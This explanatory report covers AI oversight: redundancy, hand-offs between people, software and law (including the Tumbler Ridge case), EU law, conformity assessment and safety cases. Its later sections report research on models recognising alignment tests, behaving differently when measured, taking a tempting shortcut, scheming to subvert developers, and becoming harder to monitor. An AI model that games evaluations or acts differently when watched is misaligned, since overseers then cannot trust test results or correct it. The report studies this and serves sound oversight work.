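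*Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking, but calls Perrow's conclusion overly pessimistic. It mainly objects that he considers no engineering solution other than redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, as typed answers would, or simplify the system. These alternatives are a reason to be less pessimistic than Perrow, but they don't refute his criticism of redundancy.

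Other researchers point to organisations that have run complex operations safely for long periods, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that can make such an organisation reliable, including redundancy in the form of several independent channels for communication and decisions, leaders who give safety high priority, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. The protection redundancy adds may depend on the other features, which few recruitment departments have.

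After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One reason is common-cause failure, because each additional guard might secretly be working with the attackers. His other reasons concern how people behave when they know a backup exists.

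People may put in less effort if they expect others to catch what they miss. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suggests that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet switches had apparently been installed upside down. In the interview system, a recruiter who knows that the gate has passed a transcript and that a hiring manager will read it later may see little reason to listen closely.

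People may also take greater risks because they feel protected. The provider might test its transcriber less thoroughly once the employer has a second control. Suppose that control lowers the joint miss rate from 10 to 4.6 percent, as in the earlier table, but the number of faulty transcripts doubles from 400 to 800. About 37 would then get through, compared with 40 before the second control, so nearly all of the benefit would be lost. The employer can guard against this by keeping the same limit on the transcriber's own errors, however many controls come after it.

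Norman adds that dedicated workers get around controls that stop them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down complicated passwords. A recruiter under pressure to fill a post might get around a slow review page by exporting the recordings and listening to them at double speed. More training won't necessarily fix this, because the people who do it are often the most committed.

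These mechanisms are plausible, but the size of each effect matters. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, nobody is effective at all. Bunn instead had each extra guard reduce everyone's effectiveness to 85 percent of its previous level. If we treat the guards' failures as otherwise independent, the two models give these results:

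| Guards | Force's effectiveness if each extra guard subtracts 15 points | If each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considers the multiplying model more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently don't think they are useless. He adds that a larger force can help because guards who think they are outnumbered may run away, and because having more guards makes it possible to require two people wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. But he agrees with Sagan that guards are not like spare machine parts, because they affect each other's performance.

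Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system using Sagan's ideas. In the simulation, common-cause failure could make extra guards harmful. Shirking made this problem worse and also wasted effort, but greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't settle how real guards or recruiters behave. In a 2017 talk, recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the exchange with Bunn had shown how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

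Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. The employer can do something similar at much lower cost. It could plant faulty transcripts in two sets of interviews, and tell recruiters that a colleague will check one set again and that nobody will check the other. If a recruiter working alone catches 75 percent of the faults, two recruiters will together catch more only if each still catches more than half, assuming their misses are independent.

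## How law, people and software pass a problem on to one another

A hand-off is the point at which one layer passes a problem to another for a decision or an action. When the gate in the interview system withholds a doubtful score, the applicant is no better off until a recruiter listens to the recording. This hand-off can fail even if the gate and the recruiters both do their jobs properly, for example if the recordings go into a queue that the recruiters think the provider manages.

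### What a hand-off must settle in advance

Both sides of a hand-off need to know who decides, what threshold triggers it, what information goes with it, how quickly the receiver has to respond, and whether the receiver has a duty to act or only the power to. Suppose the provider's technician sees one accent group's scores fall and has to tell the employer. The numbers in the table are placeholders.

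| What to settle | Entry for the interview system | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The head of recruitment, or a named deputy | The technician and the recruiters each wait for the other |
| Threshold | The group's average falls by 4 points over 100 interviews | The technician reports every small change, or none |
| Information | The size of the fall, the transcriber version and ten recordings | The head of recruitment gets a chart and can't tell whether the software or the applicants changed |
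| Speed | A decision within one working day | Rejections go out while the message sits in an inbox |
| Duty or power | The head of recruitment pauses the scoring or records why not | The head of recruitment may pause the scoring, but has a deadline and doesn't |

A person who is allowed to pause a system but has no duty to do so can lawfully leave it running, and in a busy hiring round there will usually be a reason to delay pausing it.

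Published safety frameworks often don't say who is responsible for carrying out a control. Carlucci and colleagues used such frameworks and legislation to describe a typical AI developer's controls, and found four control actions with no named controller. These included incident reporting and the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a system. One named controller could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but no named controller could narrow one. The companies may well have people in these roles without disclosing it, but an outsider can't check that a warning would reach anyone with the authority to stop the system.

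### Oversight has to be faster than the system

A correct decision doesn't help if it arrives after the harm. Detecting a problem, deciding what to do and doing it must together take less time than the system needs to cause harm:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Suppose the interview system emails rejections five days after each interview. The technician compares the groups' scores once a week, so a fault can go unnoticed for seven days. The head of recruitment then takes a day to decide, and switching off the scoring takes an hour. Stopping a fault can therefore take about eight days, so some applicants will get a rejection based on it even though all the staff met their deadlines. A daily comparison would cut the total to about two days.

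The times to use are the slow ones, such as those from the week when the head of recruitment is on holiday. Workload also matters. If the gate sends recruiters 20 interviews a day and they can assess only 12, the queue grows by 8 a day. After ten working days, 80 interviews are waiting, which is nearly seven days' work, so recruiters can no longer meet the three-day limit in the gate's specification.

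AI agents leave much less time. Carlucci and colleagues question delays including a 30-minute lag in monitoring, which may be too long for an agent that acts within seconds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts over 17,000 actions in a weekend-long cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. At that average rate, the agents would take roughly 180 actions in half an hour.

If people can't keep up, the fallback is to slow down at least part of the system. The software can score interviews at full speed if the email program holds every rejection for ten days, because the rejection is the step that nobody can fully undo. Alternatively, the software can pause scoring as soon as a group's average drops and let people decide whether to resume. Applicants will wait longer for an answer, and an automatic pause will sometimes stop a system that was working. But an employer that uses neither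 option is relying on oversight that will sometimes come too late.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

A hand-off can also fail when there is plenty of time. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account but had not told the police.

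O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. The company banned the account, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI also had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then shared that account with the police.

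OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Other details are disputed or unknown. British Columbia alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leadership declined. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police (cited in Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. As of late September, it had not answered a journalist's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

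| Hand-off | What happened | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software to reviewers | The automated system detected the account and people reviewed it | OpenAI's own account |
| Reviewers to leadership | Reviewers recommended telling the police and leaders declined | Allegation |
| Company to police | OpenAI made no referral before the attack | Admitted |
| Record of the ban to the system that detects returning users | OpenAI learned of the second account only after the attack | Admitted |

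The first hand-off worked: software picked out one account from a service with hundreds of millions of users, and people looked at it. The problem was the threshold for referring the case to the police. "Credible" and "imminent" are separate tests, and requiring imminence excludes the cases in which the police would have the most time to act. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, but that doesn't prove a referral would have prevented anything, since nobody outside the case can know what the police would have found or been able to do.

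A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral to the police. It limits what the user can do with ChatGPT, but it doesn't protect the people the user may attack, and it can leave the company unable to see what the user does next. The ban was a control on misuse of the product, and unless somebody told the police, there was no control on the violence itself.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when there is a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds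 in its automated systems.

According to the letter, work with experts on the criteria began "several months ago", so some of it apparently came before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Anyone who loosens a referral threshold should also apply the new one to old cases, because the people involved may still be dangerous. The interview provider faces a milder form of the same problem. If it finds that the gate was too lax in March, it should recheck the interviews that passed then as well as the new ones.

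OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the full process for referring a conversation to the police. Software flags the conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user, or escalate it to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The process sets a threshold for notification and covers much of the information involved, but it doesn't set a time limit or identify who makes the final decision. The risk must still be "imminent", although OpenAI now interprets that word more flexibly.

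OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country, kind of threat or outcome. The number shows that the hand-off to the police is in use. Judging whether the threshold is right would also require knowing how many referrals turned out to be groundless and how many dangerous users the company didn't refer. The second figure is very hard to obtain. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing these figures.

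How well investigators can judge a referral depends on the information sent with it. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his young son and attacking police officers, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, they would have struggled to tell whether he was making plans, writing fiction or responding to the chatbot's suggestions. They may still have been right to act, because doing so could have saved the child's life.

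### Did the law require a warning?

Software detected the account and people judged it, and courts are now considering whether the law also imposed a duty on the company. Seven families' lawsuits reached a federal court in California in April. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that new plaintiffs, including teachers and students who were at the school, filed another 30 in September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts theirs as the 38th case.

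The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. It held that a psychotherapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. The analogy is partly apt, since OpenAI also learned something troubling in private that the police didn't know. But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge how dangerous people are, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger. *Tarasoff* also concerned a threat to a particular woman.

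Another claim is that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. This claim wouldn't require a general duty to warn, because the duty would come from the company's own promise.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and local law is at stake (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument concerns where to hold the trial and leaves open whether the company did anything wrong. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the alleged duty was known.

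In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, a column in a Korean newspaper, the lawyer 정 (2026) explains that the company may have had a legal duty even if the case fell short of its internal threshold. The court has to decide whether the company set that threshold where the duty of care requires. The plaintiffs must also establish how specific the conversations were, who decided against a report, and whether a report could have prevented the attack.

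Canada's government has proposed a law, but it would not fully answer the question. Two weeks after the attack, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under the planned online harms law. Bill C-34, introduced in June, would do so. It would require chatbot operators above a certain size to mitigate the risk that their service communicates harmful content or encourages violence, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. Fines could reach 5 percent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

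Operators would also have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police, as JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) explains. The bill as introduced doesn't require them to notify anybody. British Columbia's attorney general had asked for such a duty and regretted its absence, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill would therefore let each company set its own threshold for notifying the police but require it to report that threshold. The bill isn't law yet. In early December it was before a committee of the House of Commons, and changes were expected, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

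### The case against a broad duty to report

People tell chatbots things they would never post in public. The Logic noted early in the debate that rules for chatbots apply to far more intimate material than rules for social media. A user who fears a visit from the police may stop talking about violent thoughts to anyone, including a chatbot that would have directed them to a crisis line.

When very few users are dangerous, even accurate software will flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Software flags 90 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 harmless people. That is an excellent false-alarm rate, but if the company reported every flag to the police, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real plan. Now suppose human reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false flags but also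 20 percent of the real ones. The police then get about 172 reports, 72 of them real, and never hear about 28 of the 100 planners. These figures are invented, but they show why a company has people review flags before reporting them to the police, and why some dangerous users will be missed even if the reviewers are good.

Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian expert on cybersecurity law, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). paNOW reports that she wants a narrowly drafted legal duty that protects users' privacy but requires companies to report when they have deep concerns about safety.

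The third objection is about incentives. 정 describes a paradox in which a company that screens conversations for danger may carry more liability than one that doesn't, because screening makes it responsible for what it finds. Under Korean law, a company that finds danger may be accused of negligence if it stays silent, and may have to defend the disclosure under data protection law if it reports. If courts punish only the companies that screen, companies have a reason to screen less.

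That objection is strong against a duty triggered only by knowledge, but weaker against one that requires every large service to screen for serious threats, because a company could no longer escape liability by switching off its software. Such a requirement would also increase surveillance. Lawmakers could reduce the other half of the problem by protecting companies that report in good faith. 정 recommends that companies decide in advance who escalates a threat and on what criteria, and record each decision in a log that nobody can alter later. A court could then judge a company by how it reached its decision, and not only by what the user did afterwards.

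US law sets a firmer hand-off for child sexual abuse material. Online services must report apparent material they know of to a single body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though they don't have to search for it. The center reviews OpenAI's reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. This material is often illegal in itself, but a violent conversation is harder to judge because the same words could come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone planning violence. Lawmakers could fairly easily name a single recipient for reports of violent conversations too. A specialist body could assess unclear threats before they reach local police, but it would still need a threshold for passing them on.

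### When a nominal human switches off a law

One layer can also disable another. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

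Suppose an employer uses software to score applicants' recordings and reject everyone who scores below 50. Article 22 of the GDPR applies because the decision is based solely on automated processing, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The employer then has a recruiter click "confirm" under a list of 200 names. Read literally, Article 22 no longer applies, because a person is now involved in the decision. The added human check has removed the applicants' protections under that article, even though the recruiter hasn't played any of the recordings.

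EU data protection authorities rejected this reading in guidelines revised in 2018. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. The conditions for effective oversight therefore help determine whether a legal right applies.

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored a woman's ability to repay, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the two companies could split the process and leave a gap in protection. The lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know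 how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't made the decision.

In February 2025, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. In that case, an Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit check. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

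It is not entirely clear how these rulings apply to the interview system, because both cases concerned credit and the court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Recruiters who always invite the top twenty on the list surely draw strongly on the ranking, while those who listen to every recording and depart from the ranking in a third of cases probably don't. The employer can keep evidence of how much recruiters rely on the ranking, such as how long they spent on each recording and how often they changed a score.

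If Article 22 applied to every decision that involves software, regardless of human involvement, an employer would gain nothing under it by paying for careful review. It may be better to attach some rights to the use of the software itself. The AI Act does this with its right to an explanation, which covers significant decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of most listed high-risk systems, whether or not somebody confirmed them. By contrast, New York's Local Law 144 let employers avoid audits by changing how much weight they gave a score.

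### What passes between provider and deployer

The credit cases depended on information that one company had and another needed. The AI Act is meant to prevent this problem for high-risk systems by dividing duties between provider and deployer and requiring each to inform the other.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer | What has to pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests the system and writes instructions | Assigns trained overseers and follows the instructions | Accuracy, known risks and oversight measures |
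| During use | Monitors performance across customers | Monitors its own use and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Data on how the system performs |
| Suspected risk | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use and tells the provider and the authority | The reason for the suspicion, then the correction |
| Serious incident | Reports to the authority, generally within 15 days | Tells the provider immediately, then the authority | What happened and to whom |

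The division makes sense because only the provider can retrain the transcriber and only the employer deals with the applicants.

Information can get lost in either direction. Suppose the provider discovers that its transcriber often drops short words when an air conditioner is running, and adds a warning to page 40 of the instructions. The employer's purchasing department files the document. The provider has warned its customer, but the recruiters don't see the warning and go on trusting transcripts of answers recorded with an air conditioner running.

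In the other direction, suppose 50 employers use the system, and recruiters at each one find and correct three errors a year where it left out the word "not". Three errors look like bad luck, so nobody reports them. If all the employers had reported their errors, the provider would have had 150 examples of the same fault, probably enough to find the cause. Human oversight worked at each employer, but the software still has the fault, which can affect any interview that recruiters don't check.

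The Act doesn't clearly require these reports. Deployers must pass performance data to the provider "where relevant", and must suspend the system and alert the authority if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. A serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of errors that disadvantages one ethnic group could qualify. A single missing "not" that a recruiter corrects in time probably meets none of these thresholds.

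The roles can also change without anyone noticing. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it. The chatbot's developer would normally have to provide information and technical access, but not if it had clearly told customers not to turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

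A contract can fill some of these gaps. For the interview system, it could require the employer to send the provider a monthly list of corrected transcripts, with personal details removed, and require the provider to report its findings within two weeks. It could also require the provider to put new warnings both in the instructions and on the ranking page, where recruiters will see them.

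## How to show that the controls meet the requirement

Suppose the provider has built the gate, the employer has trained its recruiters, and their contract covers every hand-off. Somebody still has to show that applicants are better off as a result. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the controls meet the requirement, and it has to answer three questions:

1. Does the control exist?
2. Does it do what its specification says?
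3. Does meeting the specification reduce the harm?

A control can pass the first two and fail the third. At the stricter threshold, the gate withholds scores for 750 of the 3,000 interviews a year, and 108 of those 750 have faulty transcripts. In a hiring round with 400 applicants, it would withhold about 100 scores, about 14 of them from faulty transcripts. The gate is running, its logs are complete, and it catches 90 percent of the faults. Recruiters assess all 100 interviews within three working days, as the specification requires. But the hiring manager invites the top 20 applicants on the morning the ranking opens, so none of the 100 can be invited. About 86 of them had sound transcripts and would have had a fair chance without the gate.

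An inspector who checked only the gate would find nothing wrong. To answer the third question, the employer needs evidence about invitations. It could ask two trained recruiters who haven't seen any scores to listen to a random sample of rejected applicants and count how many it should have invited. If such applicants are far more common among those whose scores the gate withheld than among the rest, the control is doing harm.

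### What each form of assurance can show

Testing shows how the system behaves under chosen conditions, so it mostly answers the second question. An audit examines records and working practices. It can establish that a control exists and, if the auditor samples the logs, that people use it as intended.

Conformity assessment, the AI Act's check before sale, can take two routes. Under internal control, the provider examines its own quality management system and technical documentation and then declares that the system complies. Providers of hiring systems use this route. Under the other, which is mainly for certain biometric systems, the system and documentation are examined by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority.

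So when the interview provider tells an employer that its product has passed conformity assessment, it means the provider itself has concluded that the product complies. The declaration has some value, because authorities can demand the supporting documents and fine the provider if the system falls short. But an employer that wants an outside opinion before it buys has to ask for one in the contract.

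A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. It uses the results of tests and audits, but it must also include the reasoning from those results to the conclusion, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

### From a legal article to a check

The Act requires the provider to assess conformity but does not specify most of the individual checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a list of them. It groups the obligations into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 sub-requirements, and attaches 66 activities. Each activity is either a process check, such as confirming that the company keeps version histories, or a test of the system. Each targets the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

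The table follows one obligation through the method. The last row applies it to the interview system.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal article | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Requirement | Technical robustness and safety |
| Sub-requirement | Accuracy and uncertainty |
| Activity | Review whether confidence scores match the model's performance (a test of the model) |
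| Interview system | Of the test transcripts with about 90 percent confidence, check that about 90 percent have no serious fault |

The gate depends on this property, which is called calibration, but calibration alone isn't enough. Since 4 percent of transcripts are faulty, a transcriber that reported 96 percent confidence for every interview would be perfectly calibrated, yet its scores wouldn't separate the faulty transcripts from the good ones. The provider therefore also has to test how many faulty transcripts the gate catches, and should run both tests separately for each accent group.

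Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are process checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. An employer could complete them all without learning whether its recruiters catch 14 percent of errors or 80 percent.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the method on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The calibration entry mentions confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds, neither of which shows that confidence matches performance, although a later entry calls for calibration curves. The results also mix completed checks with instructions for future ones. They illustrate how to organise an assessment but don't establish that the system complies. Buscemi and colleagues present the list as a reference for others to extend, and tests for human oversight seem the most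 urgent addition.

### How frontier developers' frameworks score

For the most capable models, outsiders often have little to assess except the safety frameworks that developers publish. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard.

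Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54 percent overall.

| Area | Median | Score if a company matched the best on each criterion | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | No process for finding new kinds of risk |
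| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | No measurable limit on acceptable risk |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | Research plans in place of measures against loss of control |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | No executive risk officer, and often no internal audit |

The governance gap looks the easiest to close, since other industries have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades and some AI developers already have similar arrangements. Many frameworks also use vague wording, such as saying the company "may consider" a serious step like pausing development, which makes it almost impossible for an outsider to show that the company broke a promise.

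The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues also scored only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A framework score therefore isn't enough to answer even the first of the three questions, because a company can promise a control and never build it.

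The rankings depend on the method as well. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The assessors work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company ranked third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores.

Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's framework of May 2025, and the company published a new version in February 2026. By August it had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Revisions can strengthen or weaken a framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

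### A safety case for the interview system

A safety case for the interview system could start from this conclusion: "Faulty transcripts cause no more than three applicants a year to be wrongly denied an invitation." Five claims support it. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. About 4 percent of transcripts are seriously faulty | Trained listeners compare a random sample with the recordings | 120 of 3,000 |
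| 2. The gate catches 90 percent of them | Test on marked recordings from every accent group | 12 get through |
| 3. Recruiters correctly score 95 percent of the faulty interviews they receive, before any invitations go out | Planted recordings, and the times of scores and invitations | About 5 more wrong scores |
| 4. The rates measured in tests hold in real use (weakest claim) | Checks on live interviews | No change to the figures above |
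| 5. One in ten applicants with a wrong score would otherwise have got an invitation | Two recruiters reassess a sample without seeing scores | About 2 applicants a year |

The fourth claim is the weakest because the second and third depend on it, and most of the evidence for it comes only after release. If the gate catches 70 percent of faulty transcripts in real use, about 40 applicants a year, instead of 17, would get a wrong score. Four of them would lose an invitation, which is more than the limit. The argument also covers only one hazard, so the employer would need a similar argument for each of the other hazards on its list.

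Developers of frontier models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's risk report, published in August 2026, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes.

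Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes a shorter case that a model doesn't try to subvert its developers. The developer must be able to say that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion is good evidence only if the developer would have noticed it.

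### When a model recognises the test

When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have the same problem, and that they went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

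The 96 percent doesn't show how far the results were off, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that criticizes the company for hardly estimating whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

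Two experiments suggest that the effect can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

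*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found the opposite pattern. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The two findings may be compatible, since the line in the shortcut experiment also hinted at what was being measured. If so, a regulator can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed percentage from every result, because some models will have done worse in the test than they would in real use.

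A more promising remedy is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write one instead. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations, almost the same as the 5.4 percent for real ones. The method can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

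The interview provider could similarly test its new transcriber on last month's recordings before release, if applicants have agreed to that use. A transcriber presumably doesn't recognise tests, but a scoring model built on a large language model might, and recruiters can. If the same actor reads all the planted recordings, recruiters will soon recognise the voice and know when to listen carefully.

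### Evidence after release

Even a perfectly realistic test shows only how the system worked on the day of the test. Afterwards, the provider may update the transcriber, the employer may recruit in another country, and trained recruiters may leave. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change in who applies can make the fourth claim in the safety case false without any modification to the software.

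Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use models internally long before the public gets them, and that the risk depends partly on the monitoring and procedures around a model. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but the point about timing is valid either way.

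The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for shifting the main effort from tests before release to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

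For the interview system, monitoring is simpler but slow. At the stricter threshold, the gate releases about 2,250 interviews a year, about 12 of them with faulty transcripts. If recruiters check a random 500 over the year, they should find two or three faulty transcripts. If the gate's catch rate has fallen to 70 percent, they should find about eight. An employer that treats six or more faulty transcripts as an alarm would notice such a fall about five times in six and would have a false alarm roughly one year in 30. At 15 minutes per interview, the checks would take 125 hours.

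The employer might have to wait most of a year for that answer. It still needs the random sample, but it can get an earlier warning by running planted recordings through the gate every month and repeating the accent test whenever the mix of applicants shifts or the provider changes the transcriber.

### Changing the requirement after an incident

The three questions also help after something goes wrong. If no control existed, somebody has to build one. If a control didn't meet its specification, engineers have to repair it and find out why the tests missed the fault. If the control met its specification and the harm happened anyway, the specification has to change.

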